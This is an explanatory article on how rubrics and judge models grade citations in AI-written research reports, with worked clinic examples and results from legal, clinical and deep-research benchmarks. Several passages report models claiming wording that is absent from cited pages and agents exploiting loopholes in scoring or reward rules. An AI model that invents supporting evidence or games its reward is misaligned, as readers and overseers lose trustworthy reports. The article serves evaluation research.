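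All these rules make mistakes in both directions, as the following invented examples show.

| Rule | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A quotation with straight quotation marks where the source has curly ones | "the rule cut waiting times", taken from "we found no evidence that the rule cut waiting times" |
| Normalised | A word that the PDF splits with a hyphen at the end of a line | "aids" in place of "AIDS" |
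| Elided | "Waits … fell from 50 to 35 minutes", because "Waits" is too short to count as a fragment | "The triage rule … shortened waits", taken from "The triage rule may have shortened waits" |
| Assembled | Genuine pieces with one mistyped letter | Genuine pieces in the wrong order, since the published rule sets no order |
| Fuzzy | Genuine pieces more than 300 tokens apart | "fell from 50 to 25 minutes" in an otherwise accurate sentence |

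An ellipsis that removes a qualifier is the most dangerous of these errors because the result looks like careful scholarship. Suppose the clinic's source reads "Readmissions were unchanged overall. They rose from 6% to 8% among patients over 75." A report could quote this as "Readmissions were unchanged … among patients over 75". Both fragments are genuine, long enough and in the right order, so the quotation passes the elided rule even though it reverses the finding. Limiting the size of the gap wouldn't help, since only seven words are missing. The software should restore the omitted words and give the judge the whole passage. A label such as "elided match" on the record also helps a person decide which quotations to look up.

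The way to handle a failed match depends on which mistake does more harm. When a model concludes that earlier work undercuts a paper's claim to novelty, *OpenNovelty* requires quotations from both papers. If the quotations fail the match, the system changes the conclusion to "cannot refute", because its designers would rather miss an overlap than accuse a researcher falsely. An evidence-linked item needs the opposite default, because the quotation is the writer's evidence and the claim loses its support if the quotation fails.

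### Four verdicts on support

A quotation that exists may still be irrelevant, incomplete or contrary to the claim. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four verdicts:

- **Full support:** the quotation supports every point of the claim.
- **Partial support:** the quotation supports at least one point but not all of them.
- **No support:** the quotation supports none of the points. It may be on the same topic, or use the same words about something else.
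- **Contradiction:** the quotation conflicts with at least one point, whatever it supports elsewhere.

When the judge model can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The judge also sees the user's question, which may explain who "she" is in a claim about a patient, but it must not use the question as evidence. Yeginbergen and colleagues instead had a judge rate support from 1 to 5, and they counted 1 and 2 as no support, 3 as partial support, and 4 and 5 as full support. Their scheme has no category for contradiction, so it doesn't distinguish a claim that lacks evidence from one with evidence against it.

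For the clinic, a grader who sees only the quoted words has two fragments, "The median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes after the rule began in March 2024" and "Readmissions were unchanged overall".

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clinic's triage rule began in 2024 | Full support | The quotation gives the month and year |
| 2. The median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes after the rule began | Full support | The quotation gives both figures and the order of events |
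| 3. The median waiting time fell by 30% | Full support | The percentage follows from the two figures |
| 4. The rule caused the fall | No support | The quotation puts the fall after the rule but gives no cause |
| 5. Readmissions did not rise after the rule began | Full support | The quotation describes them as unchanged |

A judge who counts the fall itself as one of claim 4's points could also rate the claim as partially supported, but that wouldn't change a score that gives credit only for full support. If the report had given the new median as 25 minutes, the verdict on claim 2 would be contradiction.

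Some claims need several passages. Claim 5 depends on both fragments, because the one on readmissions doesn't mention when the rule began. A claim that the clinic's waits are now below the national median would need one passage for the clinic and another for the country. The grader should judge such passages together and check that they use the same definition and period. If the clinic's figure is the wait for a physician and the national figure is the wait for a nurse, the passages don't support the claim, even if both are quoted accurately.

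The grader also has to know which passages belong to which claim. In the clinical study, a citation covers only the nearest claim sentence before it. GPT-4.1-mini often put its citations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6% of its claims counted as cited under this rule. If each citation could cover the five claims before it, the figure would be 86.3%. The narrow rule suits an evidence-linked item better, because a reader who finds five citations at the end of a paragraph has to work out which one belongs to which sentence.

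### On the topic but not in support

Lawyers have long checked citations by page. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. A database search quickly reveals invented cases. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) studies the harder problem of real cases that don't support the statements they're cited for.

Verma took about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and altered them in three ways. Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some citations, and with another case cited nearby in some of those from court opinions. The hardest version changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the citation supported the statement, given the lawyer's paragraph and the text of the cited page.

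The models caught at least 93% of the citations to unrelated cases. When the citation gave the wrong page of the right case, they caught 36.5% to 60.6% in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in briefs. The wrong page usually concerned the same dispute and often the same legal doctrine, and the models tended to accept this as support. In one example, the statement quoted a court on reading statements in context, but the altered citation led to a page on competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page.

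In roughly two-thirds of the altered citations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, it wrote in its explanation that the page contained wording that wasn't there. Many of the statements included a word-for-word quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quotation was missing from the cited page. A simple string match would have rejected these citations before any model judged them, which is a good reason to run the existence check first and reject any citation that fails it.

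Models that caught more errors also tended to wrongly flag more valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1% of valid citations in court opinions, but it had the lowest detection rate for wrong pages. GPT-4o had the highest detection rate, at 60.6%, but wrongly flagged 34.9% of valid citations. In a batch of 1,000 citations with 100 wrong pages, Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about 37 of the wrong pages and 37 valid citations. GPT-4o would flag about 61 of the wrong pages and 314 valid citations.

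Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and that this page, rather than the case as a whole, supported the statement. Every model detected more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. For Claude Opus 4.6, detection in court opinions rose from 36.5% to 51.5%, while false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, detection rose from 59.2% to 77.9%, but false alarms tripled from 11.9% to 36.4%. A stricter instruction should therefore be tested on valid citations as well as bad ones.

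Verma created the errors by altering citations, not by sampling mistakes that lawyers or agents make, and some altered citations remained valid by chance. Three legal analysts labelled small samples without knowing which citations had been altered, and they agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The true detection rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the measured ones. Newer models may also do better, although more capable models did not always do better in this test.

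### Accurate quotations with incomplete support

Verma's models judged citations that people had written, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can supply good evidence for their own claims. Their sources were four American guidelines on the prevention of heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections. For each subsection, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient.

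To keep the comparison fair, one model selected the guideline sections for each question, and all fourteen models under test received the same selection. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a section identifier and a short verbatim quotation from that section. The software then removed the citations, split the answer into sentences and kept those that made a clinical claim. For each one, it checked whether there was a citation and whether the quotation matched the cited section, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged how far the quotation supported the claim.

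The table shows the results of these checks for claims from eight models. Each percentage is a share of all the claims a model made, and the last column adds claims for which a later search found better quotations.

| Model | Claims | With a citation | With a verbatim quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
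| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

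Many claims from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini failed the early checks because the models left out citations or misquoted the guidelines. Almost all of Claude Opus 5's claims passed until the last check. It had a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Under an item that required only a genuine quotation after each claim, Claude Opus 5 would have scored about as high as GPT-5.4, which had twice the share of fully supported claims.

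Nearly all the shortfall was partial support. Across the fourteen models, the judge found only two contradictions among 7,049 claims with verbatim quotations, and no support at all for 118. It sorted the 3,145 claims with partial or no support by cause:

- **Unsupported addition (87%):** the claim includes a detail that the quotation lacks.
- **Inflated strength (9%):** the claim turns "may consider" into "should", for example.
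- **Inflated scope (4%):** the claim extends a finding about some patients to a wider group.
- **Causal upgrade (0.4%):** the claim turns an association into a cause.

In a typical addition, Claude Opus 5 recommended advising a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the week. Because the study grades whole sentences, this one missing detail meant the sentence didn't count as fully supported. If the grader had split it into atomic claims, most of them would have passed. The 37.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of the facts in the answers lacked evidence.

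Long sentences explain only a small part of the gap between models. More than half of Claude Opus 5's claims with verbatim quotations were at least 35 words long, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But among claims under 25 words, 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of lengths and kept its own success rate at each length, about 44.5% of its quoted claims would have been fully supported instead of 37.8%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

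The rest of the difference comes from how well the quotations covered the details in the claims, not from how much text was quoted. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both supplied about 1.2 characters of quotation for every character of claim, but Gemini's share of fully supported claims was nearly twice Claude's.

Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had read. For claims with an unsupported addition, the researchers gave the judge model the full sections and asked it to copy out supporting passages. Software then confirmed that the passages were verbatim. For Claude Opus 5, this search succeeded for 316 of 345 claims, raising the share of its claims that were fully supported from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure is less certain because the judge model both found the new passages and decided that they were sufficient, and only their wording was checked independently.

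A grader can use the same kind of search before failing a claim. If the cited section supports the claim but the quotation doesn't, the grader should record both facts, since the writer then needs to quote more rather than withdraw the claim. The claim still shouldn't count as fully supported by its quotation, because a reader can't confirm it from the quotation alone.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The original prompt asked for a short passage, which may have encouraged models to cut their quotations too early. When the researchers asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, quotations became about 27% longer, and the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because the model cited fewer claims and misquoted more often. A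 rubric item that requires support for every detail is therefore likely to get better evidence from capable models than one that asks for a short quotation, though there will be more text to read.

To validate the judge model, two of the study's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of the pairs, and with each other on 91.4%. Both agreed with the judge on all 30 pairs it rated as fully supported. But of the 30 pairs it rated as partially supported, one author rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If the same proportion of Claude Opus 5's partially supported pairs deserved full support, its share of full support would be about 45% to 47%. Seventy pairs from many models are too few to determine that share precisely, but they suggest that the judge was somewhat too strict.

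Repeating the experiment changed the result by a similar amount. In two more rounds with the same settings, Claude Opus 5 reached 43.4% and 43.2%, so the headline figure of 37.1% is the lowest of the three.

The measured rate of support also depends on the judge. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with verbatim quotations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 37.8% as fully supported, GPT-5-mini 38.9% and Grok 4.3 29.6%. For GPT-5-mini's own answers, the rate was 79.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and 65.9% with Grok 4.3. Under all three judges, even the best models failed to fully support at least a fifth of the claims for which they had supplied a genuine quotation.

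## Turning verdicts into rubric items and scores

Whether a sentence passes depends on the wording of the rubric item and the rule for combining the verdicts. The clinic sentence, for example, has four fully supported claims and one unsupported claim. If the item leaves the wording or the rule unclear, two graders can agree on every verdict and still give different marks.

### Wording an item so that graders apply it alike

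Here is an invented example of a weak item:

> The report supports its key claims with credible sources.

One grader might pass the clinic sentence because it quotes the clinic's own figures accurately. Another might fail it because nothing in the source shows that the rule caused the shorter waits. Both readings are reasonable, because the item doesn't say which claims are key, whether a link is enough, or what to do when a source supports four claims out of five. A stronger item settles these points in advance:

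This item covers every factual claim in the report, with or without a citation. It does not cover recommendations or summaries of earlier claims. Each claim needs at least one word-for-word quotation with a locator, and its quotations together must support every name, number, date, cause and qualifier in the claim. Arithmetic on quoted figures counts as support. The grader records partial support but gives it no credit. The score is the number of fully supported claims divided by the number of claims covered. If any claim about causes or patient safety lacks full support, the score is 0.

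With this wording, both graders should give the clinic sentence 0, because claim 4 is an unsupported causal claim. The last line is a policy choice, and without it the sentence would score 80%. The item should state that choice so that the writer can see it, rather than leave it to each grader.

The rule on partial support needs the most care because most of the shortfalls in the study of clinical guidelines were partial. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge prompt that is a useful model. The judge splits a claim into its material propositions and considers three scores in order. It gives 2 if the sources directly support every proposition and contradict none, 1 if they support at least one, and 0 otherwise. When in doubt, the judge must use the lower score, as in the clinical study. The prompt also includes a worked example for each score. A claim that a company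 launched in 2024 and raised $10 million gets a 1 if the source gives only the launch year.

Graders could still disagree on two points in this prompt. It accepts an equivalent paraphrase but rejects a "plausible inference", and a strict grader might treat the clinic's 30% as an inference, so the stronger item mentions arithmetic. The prompt also gives a score of 1 both to a claim with a missing detail and to a claim with a detail that the source contradicts. For a drug dose or a readmission rate, a contradiction should count as a failure.

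*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert reports, uses a simpler scheme. It labels a claim "supported" if the cited document clearly and directly contains the claim's core facts, "not supported" if it does not, and "error" if the page will not open. Two experts independently applied these definitions to 100 claims and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score is corrected for chance. However, only five of the claims ended up as "not supported", so the figure is weak evidence of how well graders agree on bad citations.

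Some items also need to name the sources that a report may use. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants graded 210 responses from three agents to 70 business tasks. Some tasks restricted the agent to authorised sources. A second expert, from a separate pool, then confirmed each grade, edited it with a one-line reason, or returned it. This reviewer checked whether each cited source existed, whether it supported the specific claim, and whether the task allowed it.

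A citation can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose a task limited the clinic report to the clinic's own records, and the report quoted a newspaper article that gave the same two medians. The article would exist and support the claim, but the task wouldn't allow it as a source. If the grader recorded only "fail", the writer would look for an error in the figures.

The consulting rubric is less precise than its reviewers' instructions. Its Data Integrity criterion combines facts, numbers and citations in a single score from 0 to 3, so a miscopied figure and an invented source both lower the same score. The second expert also worked from the first expert's grade, which can correct mistakes but can't measure how often two graders would have agreed independently.

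### Four ways to combine the verdicts

The simplest rule averages the verdicts over all claims, which gives the share of claims that are supported. An all-or-nothing rule gives a sentence credit only if all its claims pass. A weighted average counts important claims more heavily, and a gate fails the whole report if a particular kind of claim fails. In the weighted score below, the start date and the percentage each have a weight of 1, the medians and the readmissions each have a weight of 3, and the cause has a weight of 4. The last column adds the clinic sentence to a report with 19 other sentences, each containing one supported claim with a weight of 1.

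| Rule | Clinic sentence alone | Report of 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average over claims | 4/5 = 80% | 23/24 = 96% |
| All or nothing per sentence | 0/1 = 0% | 19/20 = 95% |
| Weights by importance | 8/12 = 67% | 27/31 = 87% |
| Gate on causal and safety claims | Fail | Fail |

In a long report, the average and the all-or-nothing rule almost hide the false causal claim, even though a hospital manager might act on it. The weights keep it visible, but only if the grader sets them before reading the report, because weights chosen afterwards can justify almost any score. A lenient judge who gave claim 4 partial credit of half a point would also raise the sentence's average from 80% to 90%.

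The gate is the only rule in the table under which one serious error is enough to fail a report, so it suits reports that people will act on without checking. But the judge's mistakes add up across gated claims, as they do across the parts of a split claim. If the judge correctly passes 95% of supported claims, a report with ten gated claims, all supported, would pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A gate should therefore cover few claims, and a person should confirm each failure.

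Asthana and colleagues use both an average and a gate. Let V be the percentage of a task's yes-or-no checks that a response passes (there are about 15 per task), and r̄ the mean of its five rubric scores, each from 0 to 3. The combined score is

VRS = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × (r̄ / 3) × 100,

but a zero on any criterion reduces it to 0. A response is acceptable if it has no zeros, r̄ is at least 2.5 and V is at least 80%.

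Suppose the clinic report passed 90% of the checks and scored 3 on every criterion except Data Integrity. With a 0 for Data Integrity, its score is 85 before the gate and 0 after it. With a 1, its score is 88 and the report is acceptable, since r̄ is 2.6. The gate therefore rejects the worst reports, but one with poor data integrity can still pass if everything else is excellent. The rule against zeros is redundant for acceptance, because a response with one zero has a mean of at most 2.4, which is already too low. A stricter benchmark could require at least a 2 for Data Integrity.

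The two kinds of score led to different conclusions about the agents. OpenAI's o3 averaged 61.4 on the combined score, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 38.5. Much of the gap came from the gate, which set the score to zero for 41.4% of Claude's responses but only 10.0% of o3's. Yet the share of acceptable responses was 15.7% for o3 and 12.9% for each of the other two, a difference that was not statistically significant. The combined score is more useful for comparing agents, while a client can use the acceptance rate to see how often the work would be good enough.

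### Why uncited claims must count

All of these rules depend on which claims enter the calculation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support a claim they are attached to, so it ignores claims without citations. If the clinic report gives each of its five claims one citation, its precision is 4/5, or 80%. If it deletes every citation except the one for the medians, precision rises to 100%, although a reader can now check only one claim in five. The supported share falls from 80% to 20%, because

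supported share = cited share × share of cited claims with full support.

A benchmark that reports only precision therefore rewards a writer for citing the safest claims and leaving the rest bare.

DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of 100 research tasks, grades reports in two parts. In RACE, a judge model rates comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. FACT measures citation accuracy by comparing claims with the sources cited for them. Han and colleagues object that such checks cover only some of the cited claims. An uncited claim can't lower a citation accuracy score, so graders need to report the number of uncited claims alongside it.

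The scoring method in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) has the same gap but handles partial support more carefully. A judge model compares each claim with each source it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. The average support score is the mean over all claim–source pairs, and the strong support rate is the share of pairs that score 1. For the clinic sentence with one citation per claim, the average is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 and the strong support rate is 80%.

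The average equals the share of pairs with full support minus the share with none, so the two published scores are enough to calculate the shares that Fan and colleagues don't report. The last two columns below are calculated this way and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Deep research service, 2025 | Pairs per report | Average support | Full support | Partial support | No support |
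|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 117 | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Gemini | 78 | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI had the highest rates of both full support and no support, while Gemini had the lowest rate of full support but the fewest citations with no support. Which service did best depends on how much worse a useless citation is than an incomplete one. Scoring full, partial and no support as 1, 0 and −1 assumes that the step from partial to none matters as much as the step from full to partial. A strict evidence-linked item would use the full-support rate, while an editor who has to repair the report might care more about how many citations give no support.

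Scoring each source separately also penalises claims that need several sources. A claim that compares the clinic's median with the national one would score 0 against each source, even though the two sources together prove it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by having the judge also assess the sources together.

*DEER* goes furthest in tracing uncited claims. Its software extracts the claims from a report and determines whether each one needs outside evidence. If a claim needs evidence but has no citation, a model looks for earlier sentences that the claim depends on and uses their citations. In Han and colleagues' example, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence, which has no citation, attributes the gain to layers of different materials, so the software checks it against the same source. A later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane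 has no earlier citation to use.

In the reports examined, only 62.5% of the claims with a traceable source had their own citation. Borrowing citations from other claims raised the share that the software could check to about 91%. Borrowing is a fair way to check a report's accuracy, but for an evidence-linked item, borrowed citations are worth recording separately because a reader would have to repeat the work of finding them.

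Two of the benchmark's measures bear directly on the denominator:

claim factuality = supported claims / claims with a traceable source

evidence coverage = claims with a traceable source / all claims

If the clinic report adds an unsourced claim that the rule cost nothing to introduce, claim factuality stays at 4/5 and evidence coverage falls from 5/5 to 5/6. With ten such claims, factuality would still be 80%, but coverage would be 33%. The supported share is the product of the two, so it would be 4/15, or 27%. *DEER* instead places them in separate dimensions and averages each with other measures, so unsourced claims lower the final score much less than they lower the supported share. Coverage also falls when a report summarises itself or states common knowledge, because the denominator for coverage includes every claim.

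The overall score is also an average, taken across seven dimensions. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search scored 2.11 out of 10 for information integrity, compared with 5.96 for Claude Opus 4.5 in its deep research mode. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 5.89 and 5.98, because GPT-5.2 did better on structure, style and analysis. A user who needs to trace claims would learn little from the overall scores, but a gate requiring a minimum score for information integrity would separate the two models.

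### Rubric items as training rewards

Developers also use rubric items to train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same request several times, a judge model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The agent can therefore learn to routinely exploit a loophole in the scoring rule that a grader might tolerate.

*DEEPRUBRIC* addresses the problem of incomplete rubrics by collecting the evidence first. A language model splits a topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and keeps only the questions that retrieved documents can answer. It then writes both the research request and its rubric from this tree of questions, and a second model keeps, revises or drops each result. About 9,000 of 10,000 requests survived. Each criterion has four parts:

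r = (c, P, τ, w)

Here c is the statement to check, P the supporting documents, τ the type (factual or logical) and w the weight. Logical criteria concern comparison or reasoning across the report, so they have no documents attached. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the software divides each score by 4 and takes the weighted mean.

Stored evidence can expose omissions such as the clinic's missing readmissions figure, and the weights determine how much each omission lowers the score. Suppose the four criteria are the start date (weight 0.2), the two medians (0.6), the rise in readmissions among patients over 75 (1.0), and a warning that the two new physicians could also explain the shorter waits (0.8). The report satisfies the first two completely and omits the other two, so it scores 0.8/2.6, or 31%, even though its supported share was 80%.

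However, the judge compares the report with the criterion, not with the cited sources, so a correct statement with no citation can earn full marks. *DEEPRUBRIC* therefore adds a separate citation score, which makes up 20% of the total reward. The rubric makes up 50%, format 20% and use of the search tools 10%. A report that did everything else perfectly but cited nothing could still earn 0.8.

Zhu and colleagues, who trained on the same data, give citations 15% of the final reward and define the citation score in more detail:

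citation score = 0.4 × valid references + 0.6 × support

The first term is the share of well-formed references that lead to something the agent retrieved. For the second term, the judge assesses each cited claim against all its sources together and against each source alone. The software then takes the harmonic mean of the joint result and the share of sources that help. If one source fully supports the medians and the writer adds an irrelevant one, the claim's support score falls from 1 to 0.67. With three irrelevant sources, it falls to 0.40. This discourages padding with citations, but the formula does not penalize claims that have no citations.

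Their main innovation is to reward useful evidence during the search. For each page the agent opens, the judge records how much new support it adds for each rubric item, with 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for a partial clue and 0.5 for strong new evidence. The software keeps a separate list of the evidence already found for each item. The first page with the clinic's medians could earn 0.5, and a second page with the same medians would earn 0. A page that reports the higher readmissions among older patients could earn another 0.5.

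An agent with 8 billion parameters averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks when trained with this extra credit, and 58.2 when trained only on its final reports. When Zhu and colleagues removed the lists of earlier evidence, the average on three of the benchmarks fell by 3.0 points, which suggests that much of the benefit came from not rewarding the same fact twice. A human-written rubric could likewise credit a second source only if it adds something, such as an independent measurement.

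### Citation-aware rubric rewards

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, make citations a condition for passing a rubric item. Their method, citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), trains agents on questions that have one short answer but several hidden steps. Before training, a language model turns each question into rubric items, which are simple statements with placeholders for the unknown people, places and things.

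An invented question might ask for the city where a clinic introduced a triage rule in 2024, given that the clinic's director trained at a university on an island. It yields five items:

1. Clinic A introduced a triage rule in 2024.
2. Clinic A is in city X, the answer.
3. Person B directs clinic A.
4. Person B trained at university C.
5. University C is on an island.

The method then scores the agent's response in three steps.

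- **Identification.** The judge model looks for an explicit name for each placeholder. An item goes forward only if the response names everything in it.
- **Citation.** Software extracts the web addresses that the response cites, up to a limit of 20, and collects what the agent saw of those pages. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each item.
- **Connection.** Software links each supported item to the names in it. Starting from the final answer, it keeps only the items it can reach through these links.

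The rubric reward is the number of connected items divided by the total number of items. Suppose the response names a clinic and its city, with good sources for items 1 and 2. It also names a director and a university, but for these its sources support only item 5, that the university is on an island. Three items have support, but nothing links the university to the clinic, so the reward is 2/5 instead of 3/5. Without the third step, which checks for these links, an agent could get credit for true facts about any island university.

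The 20-page limit stops an agent from citing everything it finds in case something matches. But the judge reads all the cited pages together and doesn't check which citation goes with which statement, so a response could attach every citation to the wrong sentence and still pass. An item that requires a locator for each claim is stricter in this respect.

The total reward also depends on the final answer. Let A be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, r the rubric reward, and r_max the highest rubric reward among the agent's attempts at the same question. Then

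R = (1 − α) × A + α × A × (r / r_max),

with α set to 0.3. A correct answer with half the connected evidence of the best attempt earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0, however well the response documents it, so the formula works as a gate.

One training question shows the behaviour that the rubric reward is meant to discourage. To answer it, an agent had to follow a chain of clues from a hospital charity to a Canadian city to a scenic road, then name the body that took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct answers recognised the road and gave the right body, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but never established that the city was Kingston. The agent trained with CaRR took about twice as many rounds and cited a source for each link in the chain.

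That training also raised accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared it with answer-only training on four benchmarks of difficult web searches, including BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch. When the agents had twice the context length used in training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.0 points higher on average than with answer-only training, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 6.0 points higher. On BrowseComp, the larger model scored 20.5 before reinforcement learning, 18.9 after answer-only training and 24.8 after training with CaRR.

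The agents' evidence was still far from complete. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, the larger model satisfied an average of 5.2 of 10.1 items with CaRR, compared with 4.0 after answer-only training. Even a response that the paper presents as fully solved cites an article that doesn't match one detail of the question. The question describes a spy who gave himself away to a group of foreign officers, but the article says that an old acquaintance recognised him. The agent notes the mismatch in its reasoning but accepts the article anyway.

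To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers retrained the smaller model with one change at a time.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Answer-only reward (α = 0) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Full method (α = 0.3) | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
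| Without the identification step | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Without the connection step | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| More weight on the rubric (α = 0.5) | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Removing the connection step lowered scores on BrowseComp from 17.5 to 15.1 and on xbench-DeepSearch from 54.0 to 47.7, because the agents learned to collect facts unrelated to the answer. Rewarding evidence for wrong answers was the worst change, and left the model below its starting point on all four benchmarks. A smaller weight of 0.1 gave mixed results, including a BrowseComp score of 13.0, so differences of a point or two are probably too small to interpret.

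The table has no row for training without the citation step, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from requiring sources and how much from making the agent name and connect every entity. The method also needs a question with a known answer and explicit constraints, and most research reports have neither.

Both CaRR and the training described in *Dr.Credit* improved scores on DeepResearch Bench, whose tasks call for long reports. The larger model scored 42.0 with CaRR, compared with 39.3 with answer-only training. But both papers report only the RACE scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, not the benchmark's citation accuracy. The gains could therefore have come from better writing and broader coverage, without the sources supporting the claims any better.

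## What checking costs and how often graders err

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid three professional annotators to each judge 1,952 claims extracted from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The 5,856 judgements took 294 hours, or about three minutes each. At that rate, one grader would need about ten hours to check a report with 200 claims. Each judgement cost about $2.50, so checking the report would cost about $500 with one grader and $1,500 with three.

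Three minutes is only a rough guide. The annotators read the question, the whole answer and up to ten web pages that software had found, stopping once they could decide. Then they copied out the passage that decided it and rated the claim's importance. They used only 667 of the collection's 10,011 different pages as evidence. A precise locator would spare a grader most of that reading. But the researchers left out PDFs because documents dozens of pages long would have taken too much work to check, and research reports often cite such documents.

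People also miss passages. If one annotator found evidence that settled a claim and the other two found none, Niwa and colleagues kept the verdict that had evidence. The rule makes sense because a failed search proves little, but it lets one misreading override two careful searches. Agreement was high once a passage had been chosen. Two more annotators judged 50 of the claims with that passage in front of them, and both their labels matched the original on 94%.

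### Quotations are quicker to check

The wording of a claim also affects how long it takes to check. Worledge and colleagues, at Stanford University, timed people checking seven kinds of cited answers to 480 questions. The questions included ordinary Google searches, requests for an explanation that a third-grader could follow, questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles, and requests for medical advice.

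Five kinds of answer drew on the same quotations: a list of source extracts, an answer stitched together from quotations, a paraphrase of that answer, a shorter version that added nothing to the quotations, and a version in which GPT-4 could add information. For the sixth, GPT-4 answered without sources and another program then looked for citations. The seventh came from Google's Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024.

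The 31 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw one sentence at a time beside its sources, with the cited words highlighted. The researchers timed how long each person took to decide whether the sources supported the whole sentence. They then divided each person's times by that person's average for the stitched quotations, so that slow readers didn't distort the comparison.

Paraphrasing the quotations raised the checking time by more than 40%. GPT-4's sentences with citations added afterwards took about three times as long to check as quotations. These sentences had 3.1 citations on average, compared with 1.2 in the quoted answers, which explains some of the delay. But Gemini gave at most one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than any of the five kinds built from quotations. Bad citations weren't the whole cause either, because checking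 times also rose among sentences that their sources fully supported. A reader who sees a quotation needs to check only that it fits its context. If the writer has reworded it, the reader must also compare the meanings.

The cited words were already highlighted, so the extra 40% in checking time came from rewording alone. A grader who also has to find the passage will need longer. Answers that condensed the quotations averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for the quotations, but a whole condensed answer still took about as long to check, or longer.

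Answers made of quotations were less useful, however. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave the directors' names and nationalities but never said "no", while the condensed version began with "no". When a quoted answer got less than the top rating for usefulness, its condensed version got the top rating 90% of the time. The paper also reports that usefulness rose by more than 200% from the source extracts to the freest answers. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise that much, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

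The freer answers also had weaker support. Citations fully supported 43% of the sentences in GPT-4's answers with added citations and 15% in Gemini's. Both figures are for 2024 systems and are weak evidence about current ones. The time a person needs to compare a sentence with a quotation has probably changed much less.

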